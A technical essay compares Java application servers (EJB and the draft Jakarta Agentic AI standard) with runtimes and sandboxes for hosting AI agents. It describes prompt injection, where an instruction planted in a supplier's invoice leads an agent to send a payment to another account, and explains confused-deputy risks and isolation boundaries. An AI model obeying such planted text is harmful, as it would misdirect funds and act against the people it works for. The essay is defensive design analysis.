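# Application Server Designs as Hosts for Autonomous AI Agents

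## What an application server does for its components, and what hosts an AI agent

An application server is a program that hosts other programs. Banks, airlines and retailers use application servers to keep records that many users change at the same time. The hosted programs, called components, contain the business rules, such as how to make a payment or when a booking lapses. The server provides the functions that every component needs but few business programmers want to write. It identifies callers and checks their permissions, groups database changes so that either all of them take effect or none does, creates and disposes of components, and keeps each application's code separate from the others'. The part of the server that does this is called the managed container. It is unrelated to OS containers such as Docker's, which are groups of processes that an operating system kernel isolates.

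An AI agent also needs a host. An agent is a language model in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file, sending a message or paying a bill. The software around the model is the agent runtime, also called a harness or scaffold. Its builders must decide whose permission a piece of code acts under, what to do when a job fails halfway, and how to store an idle program and bring it back. Designers of application servers worked on these problems from the late 1990s. How much of their work applies to agents depends on what they assumed about the code their servers would run.

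### Why the services left the application code

Sun Microsystems, which created Java, introduced Enterprise JavaBeans (EJB) in 1998. According to an O'Reilly book on EJB, the design combined two older technologies: transaction-processing monitors such as CICS and TUXEDO, which coordinated database work for large organisations, and distributed object systems such as CORBA, which let a program on one machine call an object on another.

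*The new EJB 3.0 specification* (Sacco, 2005) describes how a Java program that connected directly to its database had to manage its own transactions and security. That code was mixed with the business logic, which made any of the three hard to update. EJB was meant to handle transactions out of the programmer's sight. It was also meant to provide declarative security, in which the host enforces access rules written in annotations or a configuration file instead of in the component's logic. During the dot-com boom, SAP, IBM, Sun and BEA all built servers with EJB containers.

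*Enterprise JavaBeans Specification, v1.1* (Matena and Hapner, 1999) set the goal of making applications easy to write, without requiring developers to understand the low-level details of transactions and state, multi-threading or connection pooling. The successor to Sun's original, the Eclipse Foundation's *Jakarta Enterprise Beans, Core Features* (2020), repeats this goal almost word for word. Oracle donated EJB to the foundation after buying Sun, and the surrounding platform changed its name from Java EE to Jakarta EE. The specification itself is long; an O'Reilly guide to version 3.1 puts that edition at 626 pages.

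The Eclipse Foundation divides the work that programmers gave up among six roles, reasoning that better-qualified people should handle security. The programmer who writes a component is typically an expert in the business and need not know systems programming. The container's vendor builds the mechanisms that enforce security. A deployer installs the application at a company and decides which of the company's staff belong to each security role that the programmer named. The deployer can therefore change who may call a method without opening the source code.

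Some access rules cannot be expressed by a declaration attached to a method. In one of the specification's examples, ordinary employees and payroll staff may both update an employee's record, but only payroll staff may change the salary in it. The component's code has to check the caller's role through the container and enforce the rule.

### A bank transfer, step by step

To explain rollback, the Eclipse Foundation uses a component called AccountTransfer, which debits one account and credits another. Suppose a bank requires that only tellers can call the transfer method and that the method must run in a transaction. The programmer writes these rules in Java as annotations above the method.

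```
@RolesAllowed("teller")
@TransactionAttribute(REQUIRED)
public void transfer(Account from, Account to, long amount) {
    debit(from, amount);
    credit(to, amount);
}
```

Nothing in the body of the method mentions tellers or transactions. When a teller presses the button, the following happens.

1. Interception. The program on the teller's screen holds what looks like the component but is an object that the container's tools generated. No client ever touches the component itself, so the call reaches the container first.
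2. Identity. The container attaches a principal, meaning a named identity, to the call. The bank may have authenticated the teller by password and then mapped the login to an internal account; the component will see the result of the mapping. For a caller who has not logged in, the container supplies an identity that stands for "unauthenticated".
3. Role check. At installation the deployer assigned the bank's counter staff to the role "teller". The container lets the call through if the principal holds at least one of the roles on the method's list. Otherwise it throws an access exception and the method never runs.
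4. Transaction start. If the caller is already in a transaction, the method joins it. If not, the container begins a new one. It also enlists every database that the method goes on to use.
5. The method. The debit and the credit run. Should the transfer method call other components, the teller's identity and the transaction travel along with those calls by default.
6. Commit or rollback. When the method returns normally, the container commits the transaction it started, and does so before it sends the result to the client. If the two accounts sit in different databases, the container coordinates them by two-phase commit, in which every database confirms that it can commit before any of them does.

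The application server has to check the caller's role and start the transaction before the method runs. Checking the role first is natural because a refused call doesn't need a transaction.

Under this contract, the container intercepts every call to a component and provides every database connection the component uses, but it does not read the commands the component then sends directly to the database. If a bug in a transfer method debited the wrong account, all six steps would still complete normally. The design relies on the programmer for everything inside the method.

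The other feature is that methods are open by default. If neither the programmer nor the deployer assigns permissions to a method, the container must treat it as unchecked, which means that anyone may call it, so the bank's protection depends on someone remembering to write the rule about tellers.

### When the method fails

Java code signals failure by throwing an exception, and the container sorts exceptions into two classes. A system exception indicates a problem with the services that support the application. The Java EE tutorial gives the example of a connection that the component cannot obtain. An application exception reports a business condition that the caller might be able to handle, such as an insufficient balance.

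Under the Eclipse Foundation's rules, a system exception causes a rollback by default. The container logs the error, rolls back the transaction, discards the component instance (unless it is a singleton, a single instance that all clients share) and gives the caller a general exception in place of the original. An application exception does not cause a rollback by default. The container passes it to the caller unchanged and, if the container started the transaction, still tries to commit it. The designers wanted to give the caller a chance to recover. For example, a teller who learns that the balance is too low can enter a smaller sum.

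That choice can cause an error in the bank's method. If the debit succeeds but the credit fails with an application exception because the receiving account has closed, the container by default commits the debit alone. To prevent this, the programmer has to declare that the exception causes rollback, or mark the transaction for rollback before throwing the exception. The container can undo the database work in a transaction, but it cannot determine which business failures should cause it to do so.

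A client that receives the general exception also usually cannot tell whether the method completed, because the fault may lie in the network between the client and the server. If the method makes a payment, a client that tries again could pay twice.

### Creation, storage and separation

Oracle's *Sun Java System Application Server 9.1 Administration Guide* lists creating components, saving their state and moving them in and out of memory among the container's duties. The container notifies a component of these events through lifecycle callbacks, which are methods that the component's author writes and the container calls at set moments. One runs after the container has created the instance and given it the resources it declared. Another runs just before the container disposes of the instance, so that the component can release any resources it holds.

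Passivation moves an idle component from memory to storage, and activation brings it back. It applies to components that keep state for one client, such as a half-filled shopping cart. The Eclipse Foundation permits it only when the component is not in a transaction. The component can close resources that cannot be stored, such as a database connection, in a callback before passivation and reopen them in a callback after activation. The remaining state must be serializable, meaning that the container can convert it to bytes and later rebuild it. Otherwise, the container may destroy the instance.

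Passivation is designed to save memory. A stateful component is generally still lost when the container crashes, and its client has to start again with a new one. Rolling back a transaction does not restore the component's conversational state either. The database returns to its old values, but the component keeps the new ones until the programmer's code resets them.

Application servers often use class loaders to keep applications separate. Oracle's *Understanding WebLogic Server Application Classloading* defines a class loader as the part of the Java virtual machine that finds and loads program code at run time. If each application has its own loader, two applications can use different versions of the same library in one process without conflict. They still share some code. In Payara Server, according to Azul's documentation, the core Java and Jakarta classes always come from a common parent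 loader, so no application can substitute its own.

The Eclipse Foundation requires the container to isolate components from one another and from the container's internals, but lets the vendor choose how. A container may load everything into one virtual machine and separate components by class loader, or give each instance its own virtual machine and rely on the operating system to separate their memory. Java's own security checks, such as the Security Manager's control over what code can do inside a process, are optional. Separation by class loader depends on getting the visibility rules right, and vendors sometimes get them wrong. Red Hat's *Appclient module resources are visible to to the web container, EJB container*, a bug report for the WildFly server, describes files in one module that other modules could see, contrary to the platform's rules. The requirement was old, but the fault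 came to light when a new edition of the official test suite packaged its applications differently.

### How an agent runtime works

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that runs in a loop, planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. They consider a system without that loop only a prompt or a workflow. The model does the planning. The software around it turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes into new input, and may pause at certain points for a person's approval. They call the software that runs the loop the harness and the software that adds tools and memory the scaffold. The term agent runtime covers both.

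Suppose the bank gives its tellers an agent, and a teller asks it to pay a supplier's invoice. The runtime assembles a prompt from the teller's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and perhaps notes from earlier sessions. The model's reply contains a tool call, a structured request that the runtime turns into a real operation, in this case opening the invoice. So far the model has only produced text. The runtime parses the request, applies whatever checks its developers built in, opens the file and adds the contents to the prompt. The model then produces another tool call, for a transfer, with a payee and an amount from the invoice. The runtime carries this out too and returns the bank's response to the model, which may report success to the teller or, if the transfer failed, try something else.

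If the transfer goes to the AccountTransfer component, the managed container handles it exactly as before, as a method call from a teller.

An agent runtime has parts that resemble a container's. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. They list a prompt builder, a parser, a tool dispatcher, a memory writer and a permission gate among the components of such programs. All of these parts run with the full privileges of the user who launched the agent, which can include access to the shell, files, browser and stored passwords, and no internal boundary contains a fault in one of them. EJB containers, by contrast, have to keep their internal classes and state out of a component's reach.

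An agent runtime also gives less assurance that a permission check happens before the action it guards. An EJB container must check the caller before the method runs, but in an agent runtime the developers decide where the check goes, and they can put it in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues describe a loader for skills (add-on packages) that runs a package's setup code before the permission gate has checked it. They also warn of gates that come after the action they should have prevented. They gathered 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code alone, many of them for familiar kinds of programming error. Their evidence concerns agents on personal machines, and a company that runs agents as a service may divide the privileges differently.

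### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The invoice in the example came from outside the bank, and the runtime put its text into the same prompt as the teller's request. If the invoice contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, such as to send the money to another account, the model may act on it. Text that a model follows in this way, in any material the agent reads, is called prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues point out that tool results and the agent's stored memory also go into the prompt, and that text that gets into memory can influence a later session.

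This is an example of an older problem, the confused deputy, in which someone leads a trusted program to use its authority on behalf of a party who lacks it. Whoever wrote the invoice has no right to call the transfer method, but the agent can call it because it works for a teller. In the managed container, the money goes to the wrong account even though every service works correctly. The container intercepts the call, identifies the caller as the teller, approves the role, and commits the transaction after both the debit and the credit succeed.

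Conventional components can be confused deputies too. EJB allows a component to call other components under a fixed "run-as" identity instead of its caller's. The container still checks whether the original caller may call the first component, but if that component runs as an administrator and is badly written, it could then perform administrator-only actions for an ordinary user. In that case, developers can find and correct the flaw in the component's code.

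With an agent there may be no such line of code to correct, which is the main difference between an agent and a component. A programmer wrote the component's calls before anyone installed it, and input normally just selects among those calls, so someone else could review them. An agent chooses its calls as it runs, and text that it reads can change the choice. This freedom is the reason to use an agent. Reid and colleagues credit the loop with letting it try different strategies and adapt to what happens. They also note that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt, so a successful test with one invoice is weak evidence about the next.

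The difference complicates several of the container's services. Permission to call the transfer method was easy to judge because the deployer could find out what the method did. Permission to use a shell is harder to judge because it covers any command the model may later issue. Error handling also changes. An application exception goes to a caller whose programmer could plan for it, whereas an agent runtime returns the error to the model, which then generates the next action. That action may be a sensible correction, or it may repeat a payment that had already gone through.

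### Where control should sit

Engineers who accept all this still disagree about where to put the controls. Some would run the agent inside an application server, as one more kind of component. The server already authenticates callers, checks roles, and manages transactions and component lifecycles, and its administrators know how to operate these controls. The Jakarta Agentic AI project aims to standardize such agents. Running an agent this way means trusting its runtime enough to let it share a process with the managed container.

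Others would isolate the whole agent from outside its process. They assume that both the model and the runtime may go wrong, so they run the two together in an OS container or a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel), which limits the files and networks the agent can reach. The barrier holds whatever the model does. But once the agent has a connection to the payment service, the barrier cannot distinguish a right payment from a wrong one.

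A third group would check authorisation for every operation the agent requests. A checker that the model cannot alter compares each tool call with a policy or a capability, which is an unforgeable grant to perform named operations on a named resource. For the invoice, the checker decides whether to allow this amount to go to this payee, whereas the managed container checked only whether the caller was a teller. Somebody therefore has to supply a rule that distinguishes proper payments from improper ones, either before the agent starts or when it requests a payment.

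## The case for running agents inside an application server

The bank in the earlier example already runs its AccountTransfer component in an application server. The server identifies the tellers and their roles, holds the database connections and can roll back a failed transfer. If the bank runs its agent in a separate runtime, its staff have to connect that runtime to these roles, connections and transactions, then operate and patch it. They could instead write the agent as another component in the server. The server would then intercept the agent's calls to the transfer method as it does a teller's.

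The Jakarta Agentic AI project, which Reza Rahman leads at the Eclipse Foundation, makes this case most fully. In *Jakarta Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Rahman (2025) proposed a standard contract between a server and the agents it hosts. Rahman compared its role to that of Servlet for programs that answer web requests and Jakarta REST for web services, but thought the closest comparison might be Jakarta Batch, the standard for jobs that process records in bulk.

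Portability is one argument for running agents inside an application server. According to the Eclipse Foundation's draft standard, the *Jakarta Agentic AI Specification* (2026), Java developers must either adopt one vendor's agent framework or combine several technologies themselves, writing the same orchestration code each time. With a common interface, they could move an agent from one vendor's server to another's, as they can with other Jakarta components.

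The project also aims to reuse services that companies already run. In the Eclipse Foundation's *Embracing existing AI innovation through a minimal, extensible, and adaptable approach* (2026), Rahman writes that agents will "benefit from container-managed services, and adhere to familiar operational and security models". Security problems in newer runtimes support this approach. Many of the 446 advisories that Zhang and colleagues collected for OpenClaw concern familiar kinds of programming error, such as a permission check that came too late. For over twenty years, managed containers have checked callers' permissions before running methods.

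Azul, which sells the Payara server, adds an operational argument in Foojay's *What’s New In The August 2026 Azul Payara Release?* (2026). Agents run in the server's own container, so they can use database access, transactions and events unchanged, and a company has no second runtime to maintain. Developers write an agent much as they write a web service. The same release fixed a security flaw in three older lines of the server, so a mature host still has flaws, but its vendor has a routine for patching versions that customers installed years ago.

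### Where the specification stands

The current draft is dated 30 July 2026. Rahman's proposal had planned a first release by the end of 2025, and by February 2026 the target had moved to the first quarter of 2026. The project is small, with 246 commits by eight people over twelve months, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *ee4j.agentic ai* activity page. Jakarta EE's *Jakarta Agentic Artificial Intelligence 1.0 (under development)* records that in November 2025 eight members of the specification committee voted for the plan, IBM voted against it and one member did not vote. The published result gives no reasons.

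Software has appeared since the draft, but apparently no newer version of the specification has. Azul's August release included a first preview of the interface in the free Community edition of Payara, with a warning that the interface may change. In September, Grimstad (2026) reported both the milestone and this implementation in *Hashtag Jakarta EE #349*, a weekly newsletter on the platform. The agenda in *JakartaOne Livestream 2026* (Jakarta EE Working Group, 2026) lists a talk by Rahman and Luis Neto on the specification's status and future for 1 December. *Hashtag Jakarta EE #362* (Grimstad, 2026), published five days after that date, mentions no new release.

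The draft is still a first milestone and has not gone through the review required for a final specification. Foojay's *Jakarta Agentic AI Hits Its First Milestone* names a reference implementation and a compatibility test kit as the next requirements, though Jakarta EE's page already lists an early version of the test kit as available. Portability remains a goal until several vendors pass such tests.

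Even then, the standard would make the code portable but not necessarily the agent's behaviour. Each vendor chooses which model libraries to support and how to configure them, so an agent that moves to another server may send the same prompt to a different model and get a different answer.

### An agent as a managed bean

In the draft, an agent is a Java class marked `@Agent`. The server treats it as a managed bean, an object that the container creates and supplies with the other objects it needs. The standard for such beans is Contexts and Dependency Injection (CDI), a newer and lighter component model than EJB. The developer annotates the agent's methods, and the server calls them as steps in a workflow.

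| Annotation | Number per agent | Purpose | What the method may return |
|---|---|---|---|
| `@Trigger` | exactly one | receives the event that starts the workflow | nothing, or an object for later steps |
| `@Decision` | any number | determines whether the workflow goes on | true or false, a result record, or an object |
| `@Action` | any number | does a piece of work | nothing, or an object for later steps |
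| `@Outcome` | at most one | finishes a workflow that no decision or error has stopped | nothing |
| `@HandleException` | any number | responds to an error in any of the other steps | nothing |

For now, only a CDI event can start a workflow. A CDI event is an object, such as a new order, that one part of an application publishes for other parts to receive. Later versions may also let messages and web requests start workflows.

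After the trigger, the server runs the decisions and actions one at a time, and the developer can mix them freely. It sorts them by a priority number on each method or, where there is none, by an order number in the annotation. If no method has either, the server follows the order of the methods in the source file. Java does not guarantee that a program can recover that order, although the major implementations preserve it. The Eclipse Foundation therefore tells developers to number the steps if strict order matters in a portable application. An agent with only some steps numbered will fail to deploy.

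The server also passes data between steps, matching it by type. If a method needs an `Order`, the server looks first at the event that started the workflow and then at objects that earlier steps returned. If two steps returned objects of the same type, the server uses the later one.

Developers can attach validation rules to a method's parameters, such as requiring a value or limiting the length of a text. The server checks these rules before it calls the method and raises an exception if one fails. Because the rules also cover objects passed between steps, they can catch a malformed answer from a model. They check only form, so a payment instruction with a well-formed account number passes whether or not the account belongs to the supplier.

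By default, each workflow gets its own agent instance, which the container destroys when the workflow ends. A developer can instead choose one instance for the whole application, which must then handle several workflows at once. In both cases, each workflow has its own conversation with the model. Later queries in a workflow can build on earlier ones, but the server must keep that conversation separate from those of other workflows running at the same time.

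This isolation has some security value. Hostile text in one customer's order can influence later queries about that order, but it cannot reach the next customer's order through the model's conversation. Agents that keep a general memory between sessions lack this protection. However, the isolation does not cover what the developer's own code stores. If an action writes the model's summary to a database and another workflow puts that summary into a prompt, any hostile text in the summary reaches that workflow too.

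Transactions work as they do for other beans. A developer can put `@Transactional` on an action, and the container will commit or roll back that method's database work. The draft's examples apply the annotation only to single methods.

### What the model can decide

The draft gives the developer's code a small interface to the language model, with two kinds of operation. A query sends a prompt and returns either text or a value of a Java type the developer specifies, which the server builds from the model's answer. The `unwrap` operation returns the vendor's own interface, for features the common one lacks.

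In the basic pattern, a decision method sends the model a question and turns the answer into true or false. If the result is true, the server runs the next method, which the developer wrote. Because the model never names an operation, a sentence planted in an order might lead it to approve a fraudulent purchase, but could not make the agent read the payroll or pay a stranger unless the developer had written a step that does so. A reviewer can list everything the agent might do by reading the class.

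The teller's agent in the earlier example, by contrast, chooses its own tool calls in a loop. Reid and colleagues' definition of an agent requires such a loop. By that definition, the first version of Jakarta Agentic AI mostly hosts workflows with a model inside them, since the server runs each step at most once in an order the developer fixed. The comparison with batch jobs is apt. The design recovers much of what made ordinary components easy to control by taking away most of the agent's freedom to choose what to do.

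The model can still affect more than which branch of the code runs. In the draft's documentation example, an agent reads a proposed code change and asks the model which documentation files to write and what to put in them. The agent then commits the files to a new branch and opens a pull request, which someone can refuse. In the draft's customer support example, the agent sends the model's reply straight to the customer. In both examples, the model supplies the contents of an operation the developer chose. If a developer let a model's typed answer set the payee of a payment, the confused deputy problem would return in full.

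Small coding choices also matter because the server acts on whatever the decision method returns. When the method returns an object, the workflow continues unless the object is null. One sample method in the draft requests a fraud analysis and returns it as an object with a field for whether the transaction is fraudulent. The workflow continues whatever the field's value, so a later step has to check it. If the server cannot convert the model's answer, the method returns an analysis marked "not fraudulent" with zero confidence, and the workflow still continues.

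The `unwrap` operation lets developers leave the basic pattern. The project expects vendors to build on libraries such as LangChain4j and Spring AI, which can let a model choose among Java methods as tools. A developer who reaches such a library through `unwrap` can put an unrestricted tool-choosing loop inside a single decision or action, and the server treats the loop as one step. If a tool calls a protected component, the managed container still checks the caller's role, but the draft doesn't limit which tools the model may choose or what values it may pass to them.

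### An order from trigger to confirmation

The draft includes an agent that handles a shop's orders. It has seven steps.

1. Trigger. An order arrives as an event.
2. Legitimacy. A decision asks the model whether the order appears legitimate and looks for the word "yes" in its answer.
3. Stock. A decision asks the inventory service whether the goods are available.
4. Reservation. An action reserves them.
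5. Payment. A decision charges the customer and returns true if the payment clears.
6. Shipping. An action dispatches the goods.
7. Confirmation. The outcome method sends the customer a confirmation.

Only the second step uses the model, and its code is fragile. It searches the model's answer for "yes" in lower case, so "Yes" would stop a good order and "I cannot say yes" would let a doubtful one through. Elsewhere, the Eclipse Foundation advises developers to request answers as typed values instead of searching text. The steps are also unnumbered, so their sequence depends on the order of the methods in the source file.

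The fifth step is a decision, but it also takes a payment. The draft describes decisions as methods that analyse the workflow's state and determine how to proceed, and actions as methods that carry out operations, but the server does not enforce this distinction. A reviewer who checked only the actions for side effects would miss the payment.

If the card is declined, the payment method returns false and the workflow stops. The goods stay reserved because the fourth step has already run and the example has no step that releases them. An exception handler would not help, since the method returns false rather than throwing an exception. Unless the inventory service cancels old reservations by itself, the shop cannot sell those goods.

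A failure in shipping, the sixth step, is worse because the shop has already charged the customer. The example has no exception handler, so the exception goes to the container and the workflow ends. The customer has paid but receives neither goods nor a message. Marking the shipping method as transactional would undo only that method's own database changes. The charge happened in an earlier method that returned normally, and if an outside card company processed it, no database rollback can reverse it.

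The server then discards the workflow's state. If someone publishes the order event again, a new workflow starts at the first step and charges the customer a second time, unless the payment service recognises the order.

Adding an exception handler can make matters worse. Under the draft's rule, when a handler returns normally, the workflow continues with the next step. A developer might write a handler that logs the shipping error, queues the order for another attempt and returns. The next step would then send the customer a confirmation even though shipping had failed.

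The same rule can make a failed check count as passed. If the model service is down during the legitimacy check, the query throws an exception. A handler that logs the exception and returns lets the workflow continue to the stock check without establishing that the order is legitimate. If the connection to the payment service breaks, a similar handler lets the shop ship goods without knowing whether the customer has paid. By default, an EJB container would roll back the transaction.

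The handler has to throw an exception itself to stop the workflow. It could first refund the customer and release the stock, but that requires information about how far the order got. The server picks a handler by the type of the exception, regardless of the step that threw it, so network errors from the payment and shipping services may reach the same method. The payment step in the example returns only true or false, so the handler has no payment record to use. A developer could make the step return a record with the payment's details, which the server would keep for later steps.

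The draft's own fraud example shows how easy the rule is to overlook. When the model is unavailable, the example's handler marks the bank transaction as needing review and returns. Under the rule, the server should then alert the bank's security staff about a fraud finding that no step has produced. The draft does not specify what happens when the server cannot fill a parameter. If the workflow reached the outcome method, that method would replace "needs review" with "suspect".

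Most of these faults are in example code, and a careful developer could avoid them. They still limit the claim about reuse, because the container's transactions protect the database work inside each method and the serious failures in the order example happen between methods.

### What the first version leaves out

The draft has no transaction that covers a whole workflow and no standard way to register a compensation, such as a refund, for the server to run when a later step fails. It lists security among the Jakarta services that agents can use, but has no security chapter and no permission model for tools that a model selects. Developers can still use ordinary role checks to protect the components that an agent calls.

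*Jakarta Agentic AI Specification* (Rahman, December 2025), a set of slides, defers several features until after version 1.0: starting, stopping and pausing agents, retries, conditional loops, parallel steps, and circuit breakers, which stop calls to a service that keeps failing. A company that adopts the first version would have to build these itself or rely on its vendor.

The project replies that its first release is "deliberately minimal". Rahman wants to publish something small that vendors can adopt, then revise it quickly as users report back and the industry learns more about agents. The project isn't asking for a place in the Jakarta EE platform yet, so no vendor has to implement it. This is a sensible way to start a standard in a fast-changing field, where a detailed permission model written in 2025 might already need replacing. But the postponed parts include those where hosting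 an agent differs most from hosting a component.

The largest of them is the dynamic workflow. In the proposal, Rahman already expected workflows to change while they ran, and the draft includes plans for an interface to support this in a later release. According to comments in the sample code on Jakarta EE's page, logic can still be hard-coded, but the design's power lies in workflows that could change entirely at runtime through further queries to the model. If that happens, a reviewer will no longer be able to tell from the class which steps will run in which order.

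Some of the control would remain because the planned interface would connect the same annotated methods, so a model might rearrange the steps a developer wrote but not invent new ones. In the order example, however, a model could ship goods before the customer has paid just by rearranging the steps. Rahman suggests that actions may later have preconditions, which the developer would declare and the server would check. One could be that the payment has cleared.

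## The case for isolating the whole agent from outside its process

An agent inside an application server shares an operating system process with the managed container, and often with other applications. A process is a running program with its own memory, which the processor and the operating system kernel protect from other programs. Engineers who favour isolation want to keep the agent out of this shared memory and set its limits beneath the process, in the kernel or a virtual machine, where the agent's code cannot change them.

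The case for isolating the whole agent from outside its process comes largely from the history of component platforms. Researchers and vendors spent years trying to protect components from one another inside a single process.

### What class loaders leave shared

Applications with separate class loaders still run in one Java virtual machine and share its memory pool and garbage collector, which reclaims memory no longer in use.

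*I-JVM* (Geoffray, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) examined what this means for OSGi, a Java component platform that some enterprise servers use. OSGi gives each bundle of components its own class loader. Earlier research had found 25 vulnerabilities in OSGi platforms. Better checks in OSGi could remove 17 of them, but the other eight came from the virtual machine.

Two of the eight involved shared data. A component could change a variable that others relied on, or hold a lock that others needed. Five involved resources such as memory, processor time and threads. The virtual machine did not track resource use separately for each class loader, so an administrator could not tell which component was exhausting a resource, and the resulting error might appear in a component that had not caused it.

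The last problem was that the platform might be unable to stop a faulty component. Threads pass from one component's code into another's, so the platform cannot simply kill the threads that the faulty component started. Other components may also hold references to its objects, which keeps its code loaded. Sometimes the only remedy was to shut down the whole platform. A component could also shut down the platform by making Java's standard exit call, which ends the virtual machine and everything in it unless something blocks the call.

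These faults matter even if nobody has attacked the agent. If the bank's agent ran in the same process as AccountTransfer and kept loading documents into memory, it could stop tellers from making transfers. The role checks would not prevent this, because a program needs no role to use memory.

### Stronger walls inside one runtime

*Processes in KaffeOS* (Back, Hsieh and Lepreau, 2000) described a Java virtual machine that treated applications much as an operating system treats processes. It gave each application its own memory heap and tracked the memory and processor time each one used. It also checked every write of a reference and refused any that would link one application's heap to another's, so that it could reclaim all the memory of an application it had stopped. Applications could exchange data through a shared heap of fixed size. KaffeOS was at most 11% slower than the free virtual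 machine it extended, although that machine was much slower than commercial ones.

A Java standards group, the JSR-121 expert group, took up a similar idea in its *Design FAQ for the Proposed Java Application Isolation API (JSR-121)* (2002). Each application becomes an Isolate with its own static variables and shares no objects with any other. An exit call ends only the Isolate that makes it. Stopping an Isolate from outside is safe because every thread that could see its half-changed data stops too. According to the Java Community Process's *JSR 121* (2006), the final release came five years after the group formed. However, OpenJDK's *provide support for isolation API (JSR-121)*, a request to add Isolates to the HotSpot virtual machine, was resolved as "Won't Fix". According to a 2002 note in the same request, each isolated computation would probably run as a separate operating system process.

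Designers had good reason to keep trying, because calls between isolated programs were slow. Geoffray and colleagues cite figures from the experimental operating system Singularity, in which a simple call of this kind took about 2,500 processor cycles and a direct call about 10. Their own system, I-JVM, kept direct calls by letting threads cross between isolated components, and it recorded which component each thread was in. To stop a component, I-JVM altered the return addresses on each thread's stack, so that a thread about to re-enter the component raised an exception instead. I-JVM dealt with all eight vulnerabilities and slowed representative programs by 1% to 20%. Its memory accounts were only approximate, because it charged each shared object to the first component found using that object.

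Microsoft built this kind of isolation into .NET, a commercial product. Microsoft's *Application domains* promised as much isolation as separate processes without the overhead of calls between them. Before running a program, the .NET runtime verified that its code could not reach invalid memory addresses. The runtime could also unload one domain while the rest of the process continued, but only after every thread had stopped or left that domain.

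Programs on .NET 6 and later cannot create new application domains. Microsoft says these domains use a lot of resources and tells developers to isolate code with separate processes or containers instead. OpenJDK, which develops the main open-source version of Java, likewise advises developers to confine untrusted code from outside the runtime.

KaffeOS and I-JVM worked as research systems, so isolation inside a runtime is possible, but this history shows that the runtime has to be redesigned around it. The maintainers of two major runtimes preferred to leave isolation to the operating system.

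### Speculative execution

A later discovery weakened the security argument for sharing a process. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. It discards the results of a wrong prediction, but the work can leave traces, for example in the processor's cache, that other code can detect by measuring how long operations take. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) describes how an attacker could use these traces to read arbitrary memory from a victim's process.

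Isolation inside a runtime depends on a programming language rule that code cannot read an object without a reference to it. A processor executing instructions speculatively may break this rule. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) concluded that untrusted code could read all the memory in its own address space on the hardware of the time, and they knew of no comprehensive fix in software. Google, where they worked, moved Chrome's security boundary to separate processes. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (2018) explains that the most direct remedy is to take other sites' data out of the attacker's address space.

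Separate processes reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Spectre Attacks* reports that speculative execution also violates assumptions behind process separation and OS containers. The attacks leak data but do not change it.

This matters more for an agent that runs code it has written. In the basic pattern of the Jakarta draft, a developer writes every step, so hostile text in an order brings no new code into the process. If an agent instead wrote programs and ran them inside the bank's application server, those programs might be able to read the server's database passwords from memory, even if the language's access rules worked perfectly.

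### What each boundary shares

A separate process has its own memory, and the operating system can end it and reclaim that memory without the program's cooperation. But the process shares the kernel with everything else on the machine, and by default it can open any file its user can. An OS container restricts which files, networks and other processes a group of processes can see, but it still shares the kernel, so a kernel flaw may let an attacker out of the container.

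A microVM has its own kernel. InfoQ (2026) describes Amazon's Lambda MicroVMs, which separate workloads using Firecracker, a small virtual machine monitor. An attacker who breaks out of an OS container in one session is still inside that session's virtual machine. gVisor, which Google uses, is a compromise that handles a program's requests to the operating system in a kernel running as an ordinary program, so fewer requests reach the host's kernel.

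| Boundary | What workloads still share | What a fault inside can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Class loader | memory, threads, virtual machine | every application in the process |
| Process | kernel and, by default, the user's files | that user's files and network; the whole machine through a kernel flaw |
| OS container | kernel | the files and networks the administrator allows; other workloads through a kernel flaw |
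| MicroVM | virtual machine monitor and hardware | everything inside the microVM and any service it can call; other workloads through a flaw in the monitor or hardware |

### Agents as ordinary processes

*Quine* (Ke, 2026) argues that many agent frameworks rebuild, inside one process, services that operating systems have provided for decades. Agents in these frameworks typically share that process, so a crash in one can spread to others. Quine makes every agent an ordinary process under POSIX, the standard that describes Unix-like systems. The kernel assigns each agent an identity, protects its memory and schedules it, and an administrator can limit or kill it with the usual commands.

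For the invoice in the earlier example, a command might look like this.

```
./quine "List the payee and the amount" < invoice.txt
```

The agent receives the instruction as a command-line argument and the invoice as a stream of input. Quine puts the instruction, but not the input, in the system prompt, which developers train models to prioritize. Ke suggests that this may reduce some kinds of prompt manipulation but does not claim that it guarantees complete security.

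The model has four tools, which let it run a shell command, start child agents, replace itself with a fresh copy to clear its context, or exit with a code for success or failure. In one trial, an agent had eight turns to search 1,000 files. It started 10 child agents, some of which started a total of 25 more. In another, agents looked for particular passages in long texts. Loading each text whole failed on five of eight samples, while agents that read in portions and replaced themselves with fresh copies succeeded on all eight. Ke presents these trials as evidence that the design is workable, not as performance benchmarks.

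Quine relies on the kernel for protection, which is limited by default. Two Quine agents cannot read each other's memory, but if they run under the same user account, either can overwrite the other's files with a shell command. Linux can restrict each process's access to files, networks and system calls, but someone has to write those restrictions and apply them before the agent starts.

### One sandbox for each agent

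In *Architect an open blueprint for cloud-native AI agents*, published in July 2026, Red Hat assigns this job to a separate program. The blueprint divides an agent into a model, a harness and a sandbox, the environment that determines which files, programs and network addresses the agent may use. The model runs as a service elsewhere. Each agent's harness runs in its own pod, the unit in which the cluster software Kubernetes runs OS containers.

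A supervisor process starts in the pod before the agent. It fetches the agent's policy, sets up the kernel's filters and supplies credentials, then launches the harness as a child process. All outgoing traffic passes through the supervisor's proxy. These limits are in force before the model produces its first tool call.

Red Hat arranges the limits in three rings, each designed on the assumption that the ring inside it has failed. The innermost ring is the supervisor's restrictions on the process. Around it, Kubernetes restricts the pod's network access and resource use, and can run the pod in a microVM. The outermost ring uses hardware that protects the agent's memory even if an attacker has taken over the machine. Red Hat advises companies to plan for the hardware ring rather than start with it, partly because it slows some workloads.

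With one agent per pod, an administrator can stop a misbehaving agent by ending its pod, without having to work out which threads and objects belong to the agent.

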